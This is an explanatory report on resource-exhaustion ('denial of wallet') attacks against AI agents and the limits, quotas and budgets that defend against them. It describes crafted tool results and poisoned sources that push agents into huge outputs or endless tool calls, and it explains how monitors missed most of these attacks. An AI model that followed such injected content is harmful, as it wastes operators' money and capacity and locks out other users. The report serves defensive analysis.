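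Most tasks still succeeded, so a team that checked only the final answers would probably not notice the attack. On Llama-DeepSeek 70B, however, the share of tasks with a correct answer under attack was 19 percentage points below the normal success rate. Some of that gap may come from tasks that the agent solved without the long series of calls.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three monitors on the agent's output: a prompt for the model to judge whether its own behaviour looks suspicious, and two safety classifiers applied to the full record of the task. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The monitors checked for suspicious or harmful content, and none tracked spending. A usage record with one line per task would show 57,255 tokens where 87 were normal, which any simple threshold would catch.

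The attack is much harder to see in a daily total. If a service ran 10,000 tasks a day at 87 tokens each, one attacked task would raise total output by only 6.6%, and ten would raise it by 66%. An attacker who controlled a rarely used tool could therefore keep the total within normal variation and go unnoticed unless someone checked the cost of individual tasks.

Where the model runs also affects who might notice the attack. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary work on the same server as the attacked agents, the throughput of that work fell by about half. An operator with its own hardware would soon hear from users about the delay. A customer of a large commercial provider might see no slowdown, because the provider has many more machines, and would discover the attack only from the bill.

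The attack is less proven outside the laboratory. The researchers used a simulated agent with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. A real attacker would also have to get victims to connect to a malicious server, or take over one they already use. But the attacker might not need the automated search that Zhou and colleagues used to improve the text. In the Mistral test with the 658-fold increase, a handwritten version still produced 37,937 tokens, 436 times the normal number, although it worked on fewer tasks.

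### Evidence that anyone does this

OWASP's entry on these risks, "unbounded consumption", rose from tenth place in its 2025 list to sixth in 2026. The 2026 text, as the security company Invicti quotes it, emphasises that attackers can trigger expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". The higher ranking is poor evidence that such attacks have become more common, because practitioners' votes drove the rise and it mainly reflects their worries. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the votes counted for 75% of the ranking and data on 6,639 real incidents for the rest.

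Criminals have at least offered denial of wallet for sale. On 23 September 2026, Qrator Research Labs described x47.c, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one person's control) with an "AI API drain" command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* reports that the command takes a valid key and sends repeated billable requests directly to the provider. The victim's website stays up, and the requests don't pass through its filters. The seller suggested using the command against competitors, which is unusually direct evidence that the seller expects customers who want to cause financial harm.

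Qrator worked from the seller's advertisement, technical documents, screenshots and messages rather than observed attacks, so its report isn't evidence that the drain command has harmed anyone. To use the command, a buyer must already have a key. The botnet can steal login tokens for AI sites, but the documents do not show it turning them into keys that the command could use. As Qrator pointed out, anyone with a valid key could write a script that did the same thing.

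The seller also mentioned automatic top-ups, a billing setting that keeps the AI features working while the charges keep growing. Without it, a victim on prepaid credit can't lose more than the balance, but the features stop working when the credit runs out, and users will notice the outage.

There is even less evidence that attackers use crafted inputs in practice. In July 2026, the security company Bitsight warned of "token torching", which means making an AI system waste tokens through contradictory instructions, hidden puzzles or prompts that demand long answers. In *Token Torching*, Stevens argues that such requests can look normal and go unnoticed until the tokens run out or the finance department asks questions. But she told IT Brew, in *Meet the newest AI security threat*, that Bitsight had not seen a confirmed case. She had found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which people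 discussed the technique or claimed to have used it, but no proof of the claims. Forcepoint simulated a poisoned source leading an agent into endless tool calls, but had not seen a real example either.

Thefts of AI access reported during 2026 ran up large bills, but the attackers appear to have wanted the tokens. Google and Mandiant attribute the thefts they investigated to resale. The marketplace Jet Night charged about $60 a month for access that would normally cost $100 to $250. Another marketplace sold stolen access at a discount of 40 to 60%, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. After an attack on the coding tool OpenCode on 16 October, users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode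 described the incident as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model. Railway suspected the same motive but had not confirmed it.

These cases are strong evidence that unauthorised use can cost a victim hundreds of thousands of dollars before anyone stops it. But none of the reports describes inputs crafted to make the model do extra work, so we can learn little from them about energy-latency attacks. Fewer people may also want to carry out such attacks, because a thief can sell stolen tokens, while someone who makes a victim's agent write useless text gains nothing directly.

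The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, though, because a successful attack of this kind would be hard to recognise. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, notes that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know which task used the tokens and which document or tool reply came just before the extra work began, and a monthly invoice doesn't include either.

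## Choosing limits that work without recognising the attack

An operator who can't tell a hostile request from a hard question or a stuck agent can still limit the time, tokens or money that any of them uses. An attack that works by consuming resources can't get past an enforced limit on them, whether the input is random characters, a doctored photograph or a well-written maths problem. The limit also works when the input is normal and the model has been tampered with. In one attack that Gu and colleagues review, altered bits in the model's weights suppress the end-of-sequence token, but generation still stops at the output limit.

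A limit stops every request that exceeds it, whether or not the request is recognised as an attack. The detectors tested against ReasoningBomb, by contrast, missed 98.4% of its requests even when combined. But a limit also stops ordinary requests that need more than it allows, and the operator controls how many by choosing where to set it.

### Planning for the worst case

Shumailov and colleagues proposed this kind of defence alongside their sponge examples. They argued that designers should plan for the most energy an input can use, not the average, and that limiting the number of requests isn't enough. Before releasing a model, the operator would measure how much time or energy natural inputs need and then set a cut-off. Any input that exceeded it would get an error message.

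Shumailov and colleagues expect a cut-off to be enough in many cases where the attacker wants to drain a battery. A self-driving car, however, still has to act when its vision system returns an error. They say such a system must be able to cope with the worst case, if necessary with a fallback such as having the car slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver.

A cut-off in seconds or joules that suits one machine may be wrong for another. In some black-box tests, energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. A time limit also becomes stricter when the server is busy, while a token limit doesn't change with the load. If an attack triples the time per token, an ordinary answer that takes 5 seconds would take 15, and a 10-second limit would stop it.

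Planning for the worst case also reduces capacity. On Llama 3.1 8B, a sequence of 8,192 tokens needs one gibibyte of cache. A server with 40 gibibytes free can guarantee room for only 40 such sequences, although 640 would fit if they averaged 512 tokens. Lowering the maximum to 2,048 tokens would raise the guaranteed number to 160. One system that Gu and colleagues review estimates each request's length and sends it to a group of machines set up for that length, because setting up every machine for the longest requests cuts the number it can handle at once by a factor of four to eight. The estimates can be wrong, so each group still needs an enforced limit.

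### Work entering a stage and results leaving it

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a stage from limits on the results that leave it. A limit on results protects the next stage but may not protect the stage that produces them.

An object detector first proposes many candidate boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes. In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, which the survey describes, four attacks made a detector report between 152 and 300 objects. When the researchers lowered the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10, the detector reported six to eight, close to the normal five. However, the software applies this maximum after it has finished removing duplicates, so the test doesn't show that the detector did any less work.

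A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects and tracks the tracking software may compare from one video frame to the next, and applies this limit before the comparison starts. Under the SlowTrack attack, the limit alone cut tracking time from 139.9 milliseconds to 12.6. Adding rules that prune suspicious tracks reduced it to 6.3.

In text generation, each output token takes one decode step, so a maximum of 2,000 output tokens is also a maximum of 2,000 decode steps. It doesn't limit the work of reading the prompt, so a request with a 100,000-token prompt and a one-word answer would pass any output limit.

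The operator therefore needs a separate limit on prompts, which is harder to set. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that prompts ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, while most answers had between 10 and 1,000. *FineServe* (2026) found that most answers had fewer than 300 tokens whatever the task, but that prompt lengths differed greatly between tasks. A prompt limit that suits casual chat would block a request to summarise a long report, so operators may need different limits for different products.

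### Which controls guarantee a maximum

Some controls only encourage a model to do less work. Gu and colleagues rank controls on reasoning by the strength of their guarantee, from strongest to weakest:

| Control | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | Software stops the work at a set number of tokens, seconds or calls | A fixed maximum |
| Statistical stopping rule | Software stops the reasoning when the model seems confident enough, or when more reasoning seems unlikely to help | A statistical bound, if its assumptions hold |
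| Training for shorter reasoning | Training adjusts the model's weights | No maximum, only shorter reasoning in tests |
| Instruction to be brief | The prompt asks for a short answer | Nothing |

The weaker controls can still save a lot of computation. In one study, asking models to reason concisely shortened responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve, a training method, cut the average reasoning on school maths problems from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. But these results are for ordinary questions. An attacker can contradict an instruction to be brief, and a model that usually reasons briefly may still reason at length on an input found by searching for that effect.

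Statistical rules have a similar weakness. Their guarantees normally assume that future requests resemble the ones used to set the rule, but an attacker can send different ones. Gu and colleagues point out that these methods have not yet been proven to withstand reasoning attacks.

The weaker controls are most useful when combined with an enforced limit. For example, if training makes ordinary answers shorter, the operator can lower the output limit without cutting off more users' answers.

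### An output limit at the 99th percentile

The server in the earlier capacity example receives 200 ordinary requests a second and has 20,000 tokens a second to spare. Suppose its output limit is 32,000 tokens. The operator finds that 99% of ordinary answers have 2,000 tokens or fewer, with an average of 400, and lowers the limit to 2,000.

| | Limit of 32,000 | Limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest answer, compared with the average | 80 times | 5 times |
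| Hostile requests a second that use all spare capacity | 0.6 | 10 |
| Ordinary answers cut off | Almost none | 1% |

The attacker now needs 16 times as many requests to fill the server. That would stop someone with one account limited to one request a second, but not someone with a few dozen accounts. The output limit caps only the work per request, so the operator also needs a limit on the total work.

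Cutting off 1% of ordinary answers at 2,000 tokens would affect two answers a second, or 172,800 a day. If long answers were spread evenly, a person who sent 20 requests a day would have about an 18% chance each day of having at least one answer cut off. In practice, the same people would lose answers repeatedly. If 2% of requests ask for difficult proofs or long programs, and 40% of those need more than 2,000 tokens, the people who send them would have two in five of those answers cut off, while everyone else would lose about one in 500.

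Reasoning models make a single limit even less suitable. *ServeGen* (2025) found that in DeepSeek-R1 traffic the reasoning could average four times the length of the answer, and that total output was longer and more variable than on models without reasoning. A limit set at a percentile of all traffic would mostly cut off users of the reasoning model, some before they saw any answer, so that model needs its own limit.

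Cutting off an ordinary answer may not save much, either, because the server has already generated 2,000 tokens and will generate them again if the user retries. The operator could let users raise the limit for a particular request, with the extra tokens counting against a daily quota.

The measurements also have to come from clean traffic. If more than 1% of the sampled requests are hostile and run to 32,000 tokens, the 99th percentile is 32,000, and the new limit changes nothing. Measuring natural inputs before release, as Shumailov and colleagues suggest, avoids this, but the operator will have to repeat the measurement as usage changes.

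### Per-user quotas and PD3F

A quota for each user limits how much one account can take from the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, built a more flexible version, which gives each user a separate queue and a reputation score. The system compares the running time, memory use, GPU use and length of each request with those of past ordinary requests. Users whose requests look normal keep or gain priority, and users whose requests look like attacks lose it. The score also determines how long a user's answers may be:

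user's cap = *L*min + (score ÷ initial score) × (*L*max − *L*min)

Here *L*max is the output limit for the whole system, and *L*min is twice the average length of ordinary answers, or *L*max if that is smaller. If ordinary answers average 400 tokens and the system limit is 4,096, a user who has lost half their initial score gets a cap of 2,448 tokens, and one whose score has fallen to zero gets 800. The user's cap is soft. Once an answer passes it, the system makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text is repetitive, but only the system limit is guaranteed to stop the answer.

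Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six models against three attacks. In most of the tests, ordinary users completed more than four times as many requests per second as when the server took requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as when users took turns. The largest improvement over order of arrival was nearly 500%, against AutoDoS. Both the soft cap and the reputation scores contributed. On Llama 70B under AutoDoS, removing the soft cap raised the total processing time from 18,758 seconds to 67,943. Replacing the reputation scores with turn-taking cut ordinary users' throughput from 0.26 requests per second to 0.09.

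These gains probably overstate what a modern service would get, because the server in the main tests handled one request at a time, without continuous batching. The ordinary requests were mostly short tasks, such as school maths and multiple-choice questions. The experiments don't show how PD3F would treat a novelist or a programmer, because although the scoring scheme has a category for ordinary users who want long texts, no such request came up.

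PD3F can also slow a service when nobody is attacking it. Without an attack, Llama 70B completed 0.38 ordinary requests a second under PD3F, 40% fewer than the 0.63 it completed when requests were served in order of arrival. PD3F was somewhat faster on four of the other five models.

The reputation score depends on recognising unusual requests, so PD3F is partly a detector. It also gives new users the full initial score, which sets their cap at the system limit. An attacker who opened a new account for every request would always get that limit.

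### Many accounts and Bounded Escalation

GateDrain, by Gu and colleagues, also tested limits against an attacker with many accounts, using the same simulated cloud server. The test included 25 ordinary users, 12 of them signed in, and 25 attackers, none of them signed in.

The Bounded Escalation defence limits requests without trying to recognise an attack. It holds each account to an average of 0.69 cloud requests a second, processes requests from signed-in users first, and lets users who haven't signed in fill at most half of the 64 places in the system. An optional cap admits at most about 15 requests a second from all users who haven't signed in, after an initial burst of 20. When the system refuses a request, the user gets the less accurate answer that the device has already produced.

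Each attacker spread the same traffic over ten accounts, so each account sent 0.1 cloud requests a second. The quotas for 250 accounts add up to 172.5 requests a second, nearly five times what the server can process, so the quotas hardly restricted the attack. The table shows the simulated results.

| Controls | p99, signed-in users (ms) | p99, all ordinary users (ms) | Refusals, ordinary users not signed in |
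|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Per-account quotas only | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Priority for signed-in users only | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with overall cap | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

Prioritising signed-in users protected them but moved the delay to everyone else. Only the overall cap shortened the wait for both groups. It cut the p99 for ordinary users from about 1.7 seconds without a defence to 85 milliseconds, but for users who hadn't signed in, it raised refusals of legitimate requests from 2.8% to 52.1%.

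The cap refused about half of these requests because users who hadn't signed in sent about 31 cloud requests a second and it admitted only about 15, or 48%. Of the 31, 25 were hostile and 6 were ordinary. The cap doesn't distinguish between the two, so it refused both at about the same rate. Together with about 5.5 requests a second from signed-in users, the admitted requests used only 56% of the server's capacity, so the queue stayed short.

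The 85-millisecond figure covers only requests that the system admitted. Gu and colleagues estimate that the extra refusals lowered accuracy across all ordinary requests from 89.7% to 85.5%, because more people received the device's less accurate answer. A chatbot operator would need a smaller model as a similar fallback, or refused users would get no answer.

Most of the overall improvement came from the cap. In a shorter set of runs, the cap alone gave a p99 of 94 milliseconds and refused 51.9% of legitimate requests from users who hadn't signed in. A higher cap of 32 requests a second, slightly above the arrival rate, had almost no effect. With the full defence at this higher cap, refusals fell to 3.1%, but the p99 for all ordinary users rose to 1,549 milliseconds. Signed-in users kept their priority, so their p99 was still 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 under the higher cap alone.

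### When separate limits don't add up

Agents need limits on the whole task because one request can start many others. SC Media describes a simulation by Forcepoint in which a research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting more topics to investigate. Without a call budget or a limit on how far it could follow these suggestions, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits and a circuit breaker, which stops a run when it branches too much, it made one call at a cost of $0.02.

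Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price of two cents a call for the demonstration, so the 500-fold difference doesn't measure how much a real attack would cost. One call is unlikely to be enough for useful research, so the circuit breaker probably saved money by abandoning the user's task. An evaluator would need to check how often it also stops ordinary research that branches widely.

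A depth limit alone is weak. If every call returns ten more topics and the agent may follow them three levels down, it can make 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls within the limit. The operator also needs to limit the total number of calls in a run.

Even strict individual limits can allow a very large total. Suppose an operator allows 4,000 tokens per generation, 20 generations per task and 100 tasks per account each day. One account can then use 8 million output tokens a day, which would cost the operator $80 at $10 per million. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could cost the operator $80,000 a day without exceeding any limit.

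TrackShield had this problem when it was tested with a different tracker. Its limit on comparisons held, but an earlier step, which tries to recognise each object by its appearance, had no limit. Under attack, that step took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. Gu and colleagues found no study that tested a defence against an attack passing through at least two kinds of stage and measured both the resources used and the final effect on the system.

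The operator can limit the total work by keeping a budget for each task, account and service, and deducting the work of every stage from all three. Forcepoint similarly recommends a hard spending cap for each API key as well as limits on each agent run. But an attacker can use up a shared budget. With a cap of $500 a day and an attack that adds 80 cents to each task, about 625 tasks would exhaust the budget and stop the service for everyone who shares the key. Reserving part of the budget for established users would protect their access, but newcomers would still be locked out until the budget was renewed.
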